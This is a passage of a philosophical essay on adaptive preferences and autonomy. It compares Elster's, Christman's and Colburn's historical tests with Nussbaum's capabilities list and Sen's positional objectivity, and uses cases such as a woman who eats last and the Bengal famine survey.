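People can sincerely endorse a desire they formed because of restricted options, a lie or hypnosis. Frankfurt thought this history was irrelevant to whether they act freely. His critics think it can determine whether a desire is a person's own, but they disagree about how much of it an assessor needs to know and whether the person's own reaction to it should settle the question.

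### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster proposed a shortcut that requires knowing almost nothing about how a desire was formed. If a woman wants to stay in her village and is free either to stay or to leave, her desire "cannot be shaped by necessity", a phrase Natalie Stoljar quotes in her chapter of Veltman and Piper (2014), *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*. An assessor can check this without asking about the woman's childhood, by finding out whether she could live elsewhere and whether anyone would stop her from going.

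The shortcut rules out adaptation in people who have alternatives, but it does not show that people without alternatives have adapted. A monk who can no longer leave his monastery may still want to stay for the reasons that brought him there.

Elster's condition also accepts some preferences it should not, because a preference can form under a constraint and last after the constraint is removed. Suppose a girl grows up under a law that bars women from a trade, and comes to think the trade unfit for women. The government repeals the law when she is thirty, but she still thinks so. She is now free to enter the trade and free not to, so she meets Elster's condition, although necessity shaped her preference when she was a child.

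Something similar may have happened in a small American town that Stoljar describes, drawing on a magazine report. After a factory closed and many men lost their jobs, several wives became the main earners, but both spouses still treated the husband as head of the household. This idea persisted after the wages that had once supported it were gone, though religious teaching may have helped sustain it.

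An assessor could repair the condition by requiring that the person was free when the want formed, but she would then have to investigate the past after all. Even the repaired condition would miss engineered approval, because someone whose tastes an advertiser implanted may have had every option open throughout. Elster offered the original condition as a way to exclude adaptive preferences, which he regarded as only one kind of non-autonomous want.

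### Christman's first test

Christman's historical test relies on how the person reacts, or would react, to the way her desire developed. He first set it out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

- she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
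- her lack of resistance did not arise, or would not have arisen, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman sets the standard of rationality low. People's beliefs must not plainly contradict each other, and their desires must be transitive, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. He does not require objectively good reasons for a desire, because he thinks this would separate autonomy from the judgments of real people. As Mele points out, the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well.

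The second condition deals with a weakness in an earlier proposal by Robert Young, who held that people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. Christman objects that strong enough conditioning could survive this discovery, as in his example of the hypnotist. He also rejects the idea that a coherent set of desires is enough for autonomy, since brainwashers could make someone's entire life coherent.

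Christman objects to listing the processes that make desires inauthentic without considering the person's reaction to them. He argues that, for any process a critic names, he can imagine someone who autonomously wanted her choices formed that way. For example, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to make her dislike cigarettes, and the hypnosis would be no reason to discount her new dislike.

### The revised test

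Christman rewrote the test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). The new version applies to people's basic values and commitments. In his reply to Mele, Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, had already acknowledged that his focus on desires was narrow. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the revised conditions in full. A person is autonomous relative to a value if:

- she has the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills to form effective intentions based on it;
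- she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
- she would not be alienated from it if she reflected on it critically and at length, under a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of how it arose;
- no distorting factors would constrain that reflection.

A person who is alienated from a value, in this sense, feels constrained by it and wants to repudiate it, and she also judges that it has no place in any account of her life that she could accept.

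The most important change from the 1991 test is that the person now evaluates the value in light of its history, rather than the process that produced it. Amy, whose parents drilled her in tennis for money and who loves the game as an adult, fails the 1991 test if she resisted the drills or would have resisted had she understood their purpose. She can pass the revised test if she can accept tennis as part of her life, even if she thinks her parents behaved badly.

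Non-alienation is also easier to achieve than the wholehearted endorsement required in Frankfurt's later work. Christman thinks nearly everyone has some inner conflict, so a test that demanded wholeheartedness would wrongly fail people whose decisions we ordinarily respect. He also does not require people to imagine themselves without the value. In his chapter of Veltman and Piper, he explains that many autonomous people may be psychologically unable to do this. A devout woman may be unable to imagine herself without her faith, but she can consider how she acquired it and what it has done to her and her family.

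### Implanted values and covert influence

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works all day, every day, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values and erase her competing ones. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm and concludes that she had grown tired of her old life. When she reflects on her new values, she embraces them as fully as Ann embraces hers.

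Mele judges that Ann is autonomous in her devotion to philosophy and that Beth is not. They now hold and endorse the same values, so the difference must lie in how they acquired them. His explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

Christman's revised test gives the same verdict if Beth would be horrified to learn what the dean did. But if she would say that he behaved disgracefully and that she is still glad of the result, she is not alienated, and only the clause about distorting factors could disqualify her. Christman counts manipulation as a distorting factor. But Beth reasons as well as Ann does, so the only thing wrong with her reflection is that she judges her new values by those same values. If that counts as distortion, the assessor is relying on what the dean did, and Beth's reaction to it makes no difference.

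The case is less helpful for judging people influenced since birth. Beth already had values she had thought through, and the brainwashers destroyed them. An infant has no such values to destroy and very little capacity for self-control to bypass. An assessor who wants to discount the approval of people raised by persuasive AI therefore can't simply say they are like Beth.

Colburn argues that adaptive preferences result from *covert influence*, which he defines as an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. Covert influence undermines autonomy because it makes her preferences less a matter of what she has decided for herself. This account does not depend on whether she had earlier values. An assessor who suspects covert influence can tell the person the explanation and see whether it could still explain her preference. The fox's preference fails this check because he would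 lose it if he saw the explanation.

Unnoticed changes in desire often pass this check. Stoljar reports an example from Bruckner about a widow who gradually stops wanting to share experiences with her late husband and starts wanting to share them with someone new. She did not choose this change, but she could understand it and still want company, so her case does not count against Colburn.

In a later chapter, *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) calls preferences authentic if satisfying them contributes to our lives going well, and proposes that these are exactly the preferences without covert explanations. If he is right, an assessor trying to improve people's lives should give covertly explained preferences no weight. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, had already objected that Colburn had not shown anything wrong with such preferences.

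Even if Bruckner is mistaken, Colburn's definition has the same defect as Frankfurt's test. If Beth could learn everything about the brainwashing and keep her new values, she need not be unaware of what explains them, so the influence on her is not covert in Colburn's sense. A dean could therefore pass Colburn's test by using brainwashers skilled enough to make the values survive disclosure.

### A woman who eats last

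Khader discusses women in South Asia who go short of food so that their husbands and sons can eat more. She also discusses an elderly Javanese woman who remembered being told as a child that women had to discipline themselves because they were superior to men, who lacked self-control. Suppose a nutrition officer meets a woman of fifty who eats last and least, and who learned a similar lesson from her grandmother.

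To apply the 1991 test, the officer first asks the woman to think about how she came to value eating little. The officer has learned that the family kept most of its grain for the men in bad years, and that the grandmother's saying made this easier to accept. The woman considers this and replies that her grandmother was right anyway. She does not resist the process that formed her desire.

The officer next looks for anything that might have inhibited the woman's reflection. If she was faint with hunger, or her mother-in-law was listening, the officer can learn little from her answer. So the officer repeats the conversation in private after a meal and gets the same answer.

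The remaining questions are whether the woman is rational and whether she is deceiving herself. She believes that eating little makes her strong, but she has twice collapsed in the fields. If she also believes that hunger caused the collapses, the officer should point out the apparent contradiction. She explains that she meant strength of character, and that she accepts the physical harm. She also doesn't secretly eat at night while telling herself that she never does, so she passes the 1991 test.

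The revised test starts with competence. The woman runs the household and carries out her plans, although the officer should check whether long-term hunger has impaired her concentration. She is also generally capable of critical reflection. A few years ago, she reconsidered her view of schooling and persuaded her son to keep his daughter in class.

The officer then returns after the harvest and again during an illness, to see whether the woman's attitude depends on the circumstances. On the last visit, the officer asks whether the woman would teach her granddaughter to eat last. The woman hesitates and eventually says she would rather the girl ate properly.

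This answer shows a problem Quante finds in the revised test. Christman sometimes writes as if any alienation were enough to fail someone and sometimes as if only deep alienation were. The woman has misgivings about the value she holds, but she does not repudiate it or find it impossible to fit into her life. If mild alienation is enough, she may fail, along with a great many people who have ordinary regrets. She passes if only deep alienation counts, but so would almost anyone who is not in crisis. Quante also argues that a negative judgment about one's own traits can itself be an exercise of autonomy. The officer should record the hesitation either way, since it is evidence about what the woman thinks girls should have.

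The last clause is the hardest to apply. The woman never went to school and has never seen a household where women eat as much as men. Christman includes lack of minimal education and lack of exposure to alternatives among the factors that distort reflection. Whether she passes the test therefore depends on how much education and exposure are enough.

### Which history to tell

The officer also had to decide how to describe the woman's past. She could have said that a loving grandmother passed on a tradition of self-discipline, or that men who controlled the grain benefited from teaching women to go hungry. Both could be accurate, and the woman might accept her value after hearing one and reject it after hearing the other. Christman requires an adequate description of the history, but more than one may be adequate.

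Khader objects that explaining a preference by personal history assumes a single authoritative account of why someone formed it. Stoljar replies that Elster makes no such assumption, because he needs only a psychological difference between unconscious causes and deliberate planning. This may be enough to defend Elster's theory, but the officer still has to decide how to describe the history to the woman. She could describe it in several accurate ways and see whether the woman's answer changes. If it does, the officer should be less confident in any verdict.

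It is harder still when nobody can hold the conversation and the assessor has to imagine it. Quante points out that the assessor must then predict the person's reaction from either that person's own psychology or general assumptions about what people want. The first approach will reproduce any adaptation, and the second may have little to do with the person. An assessor judging a whole population should therefore interview a sample of people where possible, rather than predict what they would say.

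Adaptation can also remove the alienation that Christman's test is meant to detect. Stoljar observes that if the fox were alienated from anything, it would be his old desire for the grapes, which frustrated him. Similarly, girls who grow up expecting to keep house may think it entirely proper that their mothers taught them to expect it. Stoljar concludes that the non-alienation requirement alone would not disqualify their preferences. Christman would probably have to appeal to distortion. In another early article, he denied that a slave becomes freer when her restraints force her to give up wanting freedom.

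### What counts as distortion

Stoljar thinks this appeal can work only if Christman gives up moral neutrality. An assessor can't say that someone lacked minimal education or adequate alternatives without a standard for how much education people should have and which alternatives are adequate. The same is true of coercion. The philosopher Ann Cudd argues that a purely factual account can't distinguish a forced choice from a hard one. Nussbaum similarly thinks Elster's morally neutral account of adaptive preferences is inadequate without a theory of justice and central goods.

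Christman's 2014 chapter suggests a reply. He accepts that autonomy may require certain values, such as a sense of one's own worth, but only because people cannot govern themselves without them, not because they are good or justified. He could define distortion in the same way, by its effect on people's ability to reflect. Terror and lack of sleep make people reason badly about almost everything, so an assessor can recognize them as distortions without a view on who should eat first.

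This reply is much less convincing when the test is exposure to alternatives, because everyone grows up ignorant of most ways of living. The officer thinks it matters that the woman has never seen women eat as much as men, but not that she has never met anyone who eats less than she does. This is presumably because the officer thinks people should have enough to eat, which may be correct but is a substantive standard.

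### Khader's objection from development work

Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, uses cases from gender and development practice to argue that procedural accounts identify the wrong preferences as adaptive. The woman who eats last, for example, may be thoughtful and committed to her values. As Christman summarizes Khader's argument, people with troubling preferences are no less likely than others to live by a life plan, and most of them do not think themselves unworthy. Some people with ordinary preferences have no life plan. Khader understands the appeal of procedural accounts, which seem to let an institution question some preferences while respecting different moral views, but she concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good.

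She also argues that procedural accounts give public institutions poor guidance. In her later book, she raises the worry that if officials may override people who lack autonomy, they could deny poor women health care until the women stop starving themselves. Stoljar replies that a lack of autonomy does not justify coercion, and that such a policy would reduce the little autonomy the women have. Officials could use persuasion or incentives instead.

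Stoljar's reply deals with coercion but not with misdirected effort. An official who thinks the problem lies in how the women reason may pay for workshops on critical thinking in a village that needs food.

In his 2014 chapter, Christman answers Khader's argument about which preferences the test picks out. Most people, he says, can easily explain what kind of person they are and how they became that way. He adds that his account does not require general self-esteem. People have several practical identities, such as parent or survivor, and autonomous people act from an identity they can accept without alienation. Christman now also says that acting from this identity should reinforce their sense that it is worth having. He calls this *reflexive self-affirmation*.

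Christman illustrates the new condition with two women forced into prostitution to pay off debts. Irina never stops looking for a way to escape. She affirms herself as a survivor while rejecting the role of prostitute, so Christman thinks she keeps some autonomy. Kaew stays after paying her debt, becomes a manager and helps traffic other young women. Christman would call her autonomous if she sees herself as a resilient survivor who provides for her family and meets the other conditions, but not if she could accept the role only by thinking herself worthless. He admits it may be impossible to tell which description is right.

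Kaew's case suggests that Christman and Khader are partly answering different questions. Christman asks whether a value is a person's own, while Khader asks which preferences a public institution should question. An institution has good reason to question the trade Kaew entered even if she now affirms her place in it. Similarly, if the woman who eats last passes Christman's test, the officer has a reason not to force food on her, but no reason to send less food to the village.

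Quante makes more modest use of people's histories. He would presume that people are autonomous and investigate only when there is a specific reason for doubt. The officer would follow up evidence that someone had lied to the woman or threatened her, but would not need to justify every value the woman holds. If an AI system deliberately produced people's approval, the persuasion itself would be a reason to investigate. An assessor using this approach would know when to investigate, but she would still need a standard for judging what she finds.

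Christman also thinks that people should take part in judging their own autonomy, and that they often need friends, therapists or aid workers to help them work out what they value. But such help also influences them. If the woman rejects her grandmother's lesson after six conversations with the nutrition officer, the next assessor will have to ask how she came to reject it.

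## Checking preferences against a list of basic capabilities

The nutrition officer spent several conversations finding out how one woman had come to value eating last. With a substantive test, the officer could have started by asking whether the woman could get enough to eat. Such a test needs a standard of what everyone should be able to have, and the best known is Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

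Nussbaum wrote the list mainly for choosing basic political principles, such as constitutional guarantees. She rejects subjective welfarism and platonism as extremes, but wants to keep what is right in each. She shares the welfarists' respect for what people want, so it matters to her whether villagers are glad of clean water once they have it. But she agrees with platonists that justice comes before existing desires, so the villagers do not have to ask for the water first.

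### Ten opportunities and a threshold

Sen introduced the idea of capability in his 1979 lectures, *Equality of What?*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* recounts. He used it mainly to compare people's quality of life. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, notes that he sets no threshold and has no specific list. She does both. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* summarizes, the ten capabilities are:

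- life, meaning the chance to live to a normal age;
- bodily health, including nourishment, shelter and reproductive health;
- bodily integrity, including free movement, safety from assault and opportunities for sexual satisfaction;
- senses, imagination and thought, with an adequate education and freedom of expression and worship;
- emotions, such as love, grief and justified anger;
- practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect on it critically;
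- affiliation, which covers living with and caring about others, and having self-respect and equal standing;
- living with concern for other species and the natural world;
- play;
- control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum treats all ten capabilities as equally important, although she thinks practical reason and affiliation play a part in all the others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcus Düwell objects that a list without a ranking gives little practical guidance on contested questions. For example, if a mother marries off her ten-year-old daughter so that the girl can eat, an assessor using the list can say that the family lacks both nourishment and bodily integrity, but not which one the mother should have given up.

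In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes the list as a minimum threshold that a society must meet to claim to be basically just. An assessor can therefore use the list to discount preferences only where people fall below that threshold. A woman who is content with a plain diet that keeps her healthy may well have adapted to it, but the list provides no reason to discount her contentment. The items are also too general to set the thresholds, so someone still has to decide how much schooling or clean water is enough.

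Nussbaum's list consists of capabilities rather than *functionings*, which are the things people actually do or are, such as being well nourished. Someone who fasts for religious reasons may be as hungry as someone who cannot afford food, but only the person who cannot afford food lacks the capability to be well nourished. The person who fasts would therefore pass Nussbaum's test, even though they would fail a test of functioning. Nussbaum thinks forcing people into a whole way of living would show them too little respect.

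A person can be legally free to do something and still lack the capability to do it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, uses reading as an example. Nearly every child is born with the *basic* capability to learn to read. A child who has learned to read has the *internal* capability, but she has the full, *combined* capability only if she can also get books. An assessor therefore has to look at people's skills and circumstances as well as their legal rights.

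Even people who have an opportunity may decline it because they have adapted to a life without it. LibreTexts cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which followed people born in that year. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to continue in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to do so. An assessor who checked only whether a college place was open to them would have accepted every decision to leave without considering whether deprivation had shaped it.

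### What an assessor would find in three cases

Nussbaum and Baber disagree about whether Vasanti, Jayamma and the village women of Andhra Pradesh had adapted preferences. An assessor using the list can judge each case without settling that dispute.

Vasanti always thought that her husband's beatings were bad, but according to Nussbaum, she lacked the idea that they violated her rights because she saw abuse as part of a woman's lot. An assessor would find that Vasanti lacked bodily integrity, since she was not safe from assault. She also lacked material control over her environment, since she had good reason to think she could not support herself if she left. The fact that she stayed for years is therefore not evidence that women like her don't need police protection or access to work. She later helped other battered women report their husbands.

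Jayamma had adapted more deeply in some respects and not at all in others. She firmly defended her bodily integrity, but at the kiln she accepted unequal pay and having no chance of promotion. At home she did all the housework and supported the children from her wages while her husband spent his on himself, and none of this struck her as wrong. An assessor would find that Jayamma could not work on equal terms with men, and would give her acceptance of the pay no weight in deciding what women should earn. Discounting this one preference would not give the assessor a reason to distrust Jayamma's judgment in general, including her views on bodily integrity.

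An assessor would find that the women in Andhra Pradesh lacked bodily health, and a doctor and a water engineer could have established this without asking them how they felt. The women had not thought it bad that they lacked electricity, teachers and buses. After the government programme, they began to wash more often and keep flies off their food. When Nussbaum asked them about the biggest change, they answered, "We are cleaner now." Vasanti already knew that her situation was bad, but Nussbaum thinks these women had to learn both that theirs was bad and that, as citizens, they had a right to a better one.

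In each case the verdict depends on a missing opportunity, not on how the woman came to accept its absence. Nussbaum says that, when a society chooses its basic principles, she would give no weight to a habituated preference for going without something on the list but would count an equally habituated preference for having it. Dorsey could fairly reply that habituation is then irrelevant to whether a preference counts. Habituation still helps explain why people who lack something so important may not complain.

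### Harsanyi and Brandt on correcting desires

Many utilitarians agree that some preferences should not count, but hope to identify them without a theory of what is good for people. Their simplest correction is to supply missing facts. The economist Christopher Bliss, for example, would let experts correct people in a poor country who do not realize how unhealthy they are.

The economist John Harsanyi held that what is good for a person is ultimately determined by her own wants. But he distinguished her *manifest* preferences, which her behaviour reveals, from her *true* preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He thought social policy should satisfy only people's true preferences.

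Nussbaum concentrates on Harsanyi's state-of-mind condition. Vasanti was afraid of her husband and of destitution, and Jayamma was used to thinking that unequal treatment was women's lot. Neither seems to have been well placed to choose rationally. But if the right state of mind requires freedom from fear and hierarchy, and a sense of one's own worth, Harsanyi has added values that he did not derive from anyone's preferences. He also excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are a person's true preferences, because he thinks utilitarian morality rests on goodwill within a moral community. Nussbaum takes this as a sign that he cares more about respect for persons than about satisfying preferences.

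The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to avoid relying on values. His "cognitive psychotherapy" is a long process of reflection on available information, free from the influence of other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process or result from it. He expected the process to remove desires that rest on false beliefs or untypical examples, along with attitudes that people had absorbed from their culture and could not have got from experience, such as an aversion to collecting garbage or to marrying someone of another race. He also expected it to weaken desires that early deprivation had exaggerated, such as those of a man who grew up poor in the Depression and became wealthy, but still wore second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save for his old age.

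Nussbaum objects that removing culturally taught attitudes would remove too much. An untaught child might feel no disdain for garbage collectors, but might also feel no aversion to cruelty or concern for the poor. Nobody can call the thrifty man's desire for security exaggerated without some view of how much security is worth wanting. Even Brandt's ban on prestige and punishment reflects the value he places on independence.

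Brandt has a partial answer about cruelty. Someone who reflected vividly on what cruelty does to its victims might keep her aversion to it, but she might lose a disdain for garbage collectors after getting to know some. This depends, however, on what she already cares about. A sadist could know every relevant fact about cruelty and still enjoy it, and Brandt's method gives no further reason to disregard his desire. Nussbaum's point about the thrifty man is harder to answer, because we need some standard for what counts as "exaggerated".

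### Whether procedures collapse into substance

Nussbaum concludes that any procedure we could accept would contain so many values that it would amount to an account of what is good. She tests this on the best feminist procedure she knows, from the philosopher Jean Hampton. Hampton's test is meant to detect relationships that exploit people's readiness to give love and care. Hampton assumes that everyone has equal worth and certain legitimate interests, but does not say what those interests are. To apply the test to a marriage, an assessor would have to decide whether a wife has a legitimate interest in being able to seek a job, which would already mean writing a list of such interests.

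If Nussbaum is right, the procedural tests are less neutral than they look, as Stoljar argued about Christman's test. An officer who relies on a standard of adequate schooling ought to state it so that others can dispute it. She may also waste time working out what the woman would want under ideal conditions when she could check whether the woman has enough food.

But a procedure can express values without deciding the answer in advance. Courts' refusal to hear confessions obtained by torture expresses a value, but it does not settle who committed the crime. Likewise, the officer can forbid threats during the interview without having decided that the woman ought to eat more. If she reflects freely and still wants to eat last, the procedural test and the list give different verdicts, so the procedure has not simply turned into the list.

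A proceduralist can also reply, as Christman does, that such values belong in the procedure only because people cannot govern themselves without them. Terlazzo suggests a test based on this idea, which would treat a preference as suspect if the person would probably not want to keep it after thinking about it carefully in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's could help identify likely obstacles to such thinking. Once someone had overcome those obstacles and reflected, her preference would count, whatever it was for.

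A proceduralist can readily discount preferences formed under hunger, terror or illiteracy, which are plainly obstacles to reflection. This approach works less well for inequalities such as unequal pay. A well-fed, educated woman may reflect perfectly well under a law that gives her brother all the family's land, and still approve of it. A proceduralist must then either give her approval full weight or object that the law is unfair to women, which is a substantive judgment. Nussbaum's argument is therefore strongest on questions about what people owe one another.

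Nussbaum makes a similar point with "Haimanti", a 1913 story by Tagore. The narrator loves his educated young wife and respects her mind. His parents begin to mistreat her when they learn her father is less rich than they had thought. A doctor warns that she will become very ill unless she gets away, but the narrator's father forbids her to leave. The narrator does nothing, and she dies. Nussbaum argues that he knows the facts and gives his wife's interests the same consideration as his own, since he regards both as subject to tradition. A procedure of equal treatment would therefore not have saved her.

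A proceduralist could answer that the narrator does not really endorse what he did, because he tells the story as a confession of cowardice. Nussbaum replies that his obedience is as much a part of him as his love. An assessor does not need to settle this disagreement to see that Haimanti was unable to leave a house that was making her ill.

### The role left for desire

People's desires still help Nussbaum decide what belongs on the list. She included little about property in early versions, partly because she associated property rights with libertarian attacks on redistribution. Women in India then told her how much they wanted equal inheritance and land in their own names, and she gave property a more prominent place. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on adding concern for other species, but some South Asian participants thought this a romantic distraction while people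 were suffering. They never agreed, so she has less confidence in that item. An assessor can therefore be quicker to discount people's acceptance of hunger than their indifference to wildlife.

Desires also help to justify the list. Nussbaum argues that, by Elster's test of reversibility, the desire for central capabilities looks learned rather than adapted, because it changes in only one direction. Women who have learned to read do not want to become illiterate again, and the women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to return to their old way of life. Nussbaum says that none of her stories could plausibly be told in reverse, and that this one-way change makes a society built on the list more likely to be stable, because people will defend what they have gained.

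Some women do give up paid work or return to wearing the veil. Nussbaum replies that they have changed what they do without wanting to take the choice away from others. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed making it compulsory. Iran is a harder case, since some women there apparently did campaign for general restrictions. Nussbaum thinks it very unlikely that they foresaw how repressive the regime would be. She may be right, but she offers no evidence of what they expected, and the same reply could explain away almost any counterexample.

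Her examples also favour her conclusion. Many come from women's self-help groups, and she concedes that this gives an optimistic picture. Women who tried such a group and disliked it are less likely to appear in her stories.

Nussbaum herself raises the deeper difficulty that any government could justify itself by pointing to desires it had created. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that laws shape people's preferences, so those preferences cannot by themselves justify the laws. Nussbaum answers that culture can blunt the desires for food, health, security, movement and the use of reason, but cannot remove them. She quotes the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who said that no argument can convince a hungry man that he is not hungry.

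If persuasive AI could remove even these desires, people's unwillingness to go back would no longer support the list. Nussbaum could still defend the list, because she argues mainly from considered judgments about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, but she would lose an important check on those judgments.

### Paternalism

An official who uses the list may seem to be telling people what is good for them. Nussbaum replies that she would guarantee opportunities without making anyone take them. She compares this with religious liberty. A state can protect everyone's freedom of conscience, even against the wishes of a majority, without imposing a religion.

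Terlazzo accepts that this respects people's freedom to live by their own convictions, but she thinks it still fails to respect them as authorities on their own good. Her example is a woman who has thought carefully about genital cutting and finds uncut genitals ugly. If the state officially holds that bodily integrity is part of a fully human life, it tells this woman that her considered convictions are incompatible with her flourishing. On one reading of Nussbaum, the disrespect is worse for a woman who grew up deprived, because she would have to change her preference for it to count, while a woman from a privileged background could have the same preference respected.

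In her later work, Nussbaum presents the list as one that citizens with different ideas of the good life can all accept for political purposes. Terlazzo doubts that this solves the problem, because Nussbaum still links the capabilities to a fully human life. An assessor can avoid much of the disrespect by claiming less. A ministry that opens girls' schools can say that some parents' contentment with illiteracy is no reason to withhold schooling, without telling those parents that their own lives are less than human. They may still resent the decision.

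A related complaint, made by Peter Levine in *introducing the Capabilities Approach*, is that Nussbaum makes the state ultimately, and sometimes solely, responsible for people's capabilities. The women she describes did a good deal for themselves and each other, for instance by making and showing videos through the Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an Indian organization. But an assessor can use the list to find out what people lack without holding that the government must supply all of it.

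### Who writes the list

Alison Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning about well-being*, objects to how Nussbaum justifies her list. When poor women's desires conflict with the list, its supporters can call those desires adaptive, but they do not test their own desires in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her charge as one of illiberalism and neo-colonialism, since people with power keep the final say over which other voices matter. The list may omit capabilities that the excluded people would have added. Jaggar also points out that agreement among people who already share certain intuitions shows only that those intuitions are consistent with each other.

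Nussbaum can point out that she changed the list after listening to women in India, as the example of property shows. But she decided which of their desires to learn from, so the example only partly answers the objection. Jaggar does not reject the capabilities themselves, but she would justify them mainly through discourse ethics, which bases principles on what everyone affected could agree to in fair discussion. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* takes up this proposal and argues that it can meet standards for a global ethic that both of Nussbaum's own justifications fail.

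However, open discussion brings back the original problem. According to LibreTexts, a group brought up to expect little may leave out capabilities it wrongly thinks are beyond its reach. If organizers exclude such people, they do what Jaggar objects to, but if they simply count votes, adapted preferences may determine the result. Organizers can reduce both dangers by letting everyone speak, showing people what others in similar circumstances have achieved, and asking for reasons as well as votes. An assessor can also rely mainly on the least disputed items, much as Khader does with her thinner standard of basic flourishing.

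Critics also suspect that the list reflects Western values. Nussbaum responds by citing Jawaharlal Nehru, who led India's independence movement and wrote from a British prison that most Indians had come to accept being servants in their own country. He considered this a greater victory for Britain, a psychological one, than any it had won by military force, so recognizing adapted preferences was part of his case against colonial rule. His example shows that colonized people can use the idea against their rulers. But a foreign official who diagnoses adaptation in a village she hardly knows is in a different position, because Nehru was writing about his own people and included himself among them.

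### Steps for using the list

An assessor could apply the test as follows:

1. Identify exactly what the person approves of and which capability it affects. If it affects none, the list gives no reason to discount her approval.
2. Find out whether she has that capability, using evidence other than her satisfaction. Check her skills, money, time and safety, and what it would cost her to use the opportunity.
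3. Compare her situation with a threshold set in advance and open to challenge.
4. If she is above the threshold but declines the opportunity, respect her choice, while checking whether fear or past deprivation explains it.
5. If she is below the threshold, do not treat her approval as a reason to withhold the opportunity. Consult her about how to provide it, and leave her free to refuse it.
6. Ask people who have gained the opportunity whether they would give it up, and ask people who reject it why. Be less confident in the verdict if their objections are good.

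For the woman who eats last, the relevant capability is bodily health. The officer can weigh her and find out how much grain the family has and who controls it. If there is enough for everyone, and nobody would punish or shame her for taking a full share, she has the capability and may choose not to use it. If the men keep most of the grain in bad years, she lacks it, and the officer should count her as someone who needs food. Her own wish for her granddaughter to eat properly supports that decision.

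The steps are harder to follow in a civilization whose members have food, schooling and safety, and approve of their lives because AI systems persuaded them to. The capability most in doubt would be practical reason, the ability to form and criticize one's own ideas of the good, and perhaps political control as well. To check for practical reason, an assessor would have to ask whether people can question what the systems taught them and what happens to those who do, so she would need the procedural tests again.

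## Checking self-reports against the position of the person reporting

An assessor who uses Nussbaum's list has to find out what people lack, and asking them is often the cheapest way. India's national surveys, for example, commonly measure illness by asking people whether they have been ill. But people who have adapted to poor health may neither complain about it nor report it. Sen, whose account of habituation Nussbaum adopted, proposed a way to interpret such reports without taking them at face value or dismissing them as personal whims.

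### Observations that depend on position

In *Objectivity and Position*, Sen (1992) gives the example of someone who says the moon looks small from where she is. Anyone standing there could confirm this, and it doesn't conflict with what astronomers know about the moon's mass or with how big the moon looked to Neil Armstrong when he stood on it. Sen calls an observation *positionally objective* if anyone in the same position would make it, even if it is misleading from a wider view.

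A person's position can include any circumstance that affects what she observes, not just her location, so her schooling and her contact with doctors are part of her position when she judges her own health.

Subjective judgments come from a person's own mind or are peculiar to her. Sen's example is an honest racist who is sure that members of another race have terrible defects of character but has never tried to observe whether they do. The malnourished village women who did not think of themselves as malnourished were not being subjective in this sense, because their neighbours, with the same schooling and no clinic nearby, would probably have said the same.

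A positionally objective belief can be the most reasonable one available. Suppose you toss a fair coin, look at it, and cover it with your hand. You know how it landed, but I can't see it, so I should bet as if the chances were even, as should anyone else in my position. Vasanti's mistaken belief that her family would not take her back was reasonable in the same way. An assessor can therefore regard someone's judgment as reasonable and still decline to rely on it as evidence.

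### Combining observations

People have to compare observations from several positions to find out how big the moon is. Sen calls the result of such comparison and scrutiny a *trans-positional* view. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described objectivity as a "view from nowhere". Sen replies that people always observe from somewhere, so they have to build any such view out of observations from particular positions.

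He likens this to the problem of combining many individuals' preferences into one social choice, except that some observations deserve more weight than others. For example, an observation might get priority because it helps fit the others together. He doesn't claim that a satisfactory combined view always exists, or that it will be unambiguous when it does.

A survey from the Bengal famine of 1943, which Sen (1987) discusses in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, shows why self-reports need to be checked against the position of the person reporting. An investigator asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and their answers suggested that the famine had killed more men than women. But relief officials were reluctant to support able-bodied men, so the recipients seem to have been mostly women. A woman typically has more male than female relatives in her immediate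 family, since she counts her husband but not herself. She would therefore have been more likely to report a dead man even if equal numbers of men and women had died. More complete data indicated that the sex ratio of the dead was much the same as in normal times, so the survey's total was misleading even if every woman answered truthfully.

In health, the main comparison is between patients' and doctors' views. Sen (2002), in *Health*, calls the patient's perceptions the "internal" view and the observations of doctors or pathologists the "external" view, and thinks a good practitioner would want both. Which view deserves priority depends on the condition. Pain and nausea are part of being ill, so a doctor can hardly tell someone who feels no pain that she is in pain. High blood pressure usually causes no sensation, so a patient's impression of it is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

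### How much to include in a position

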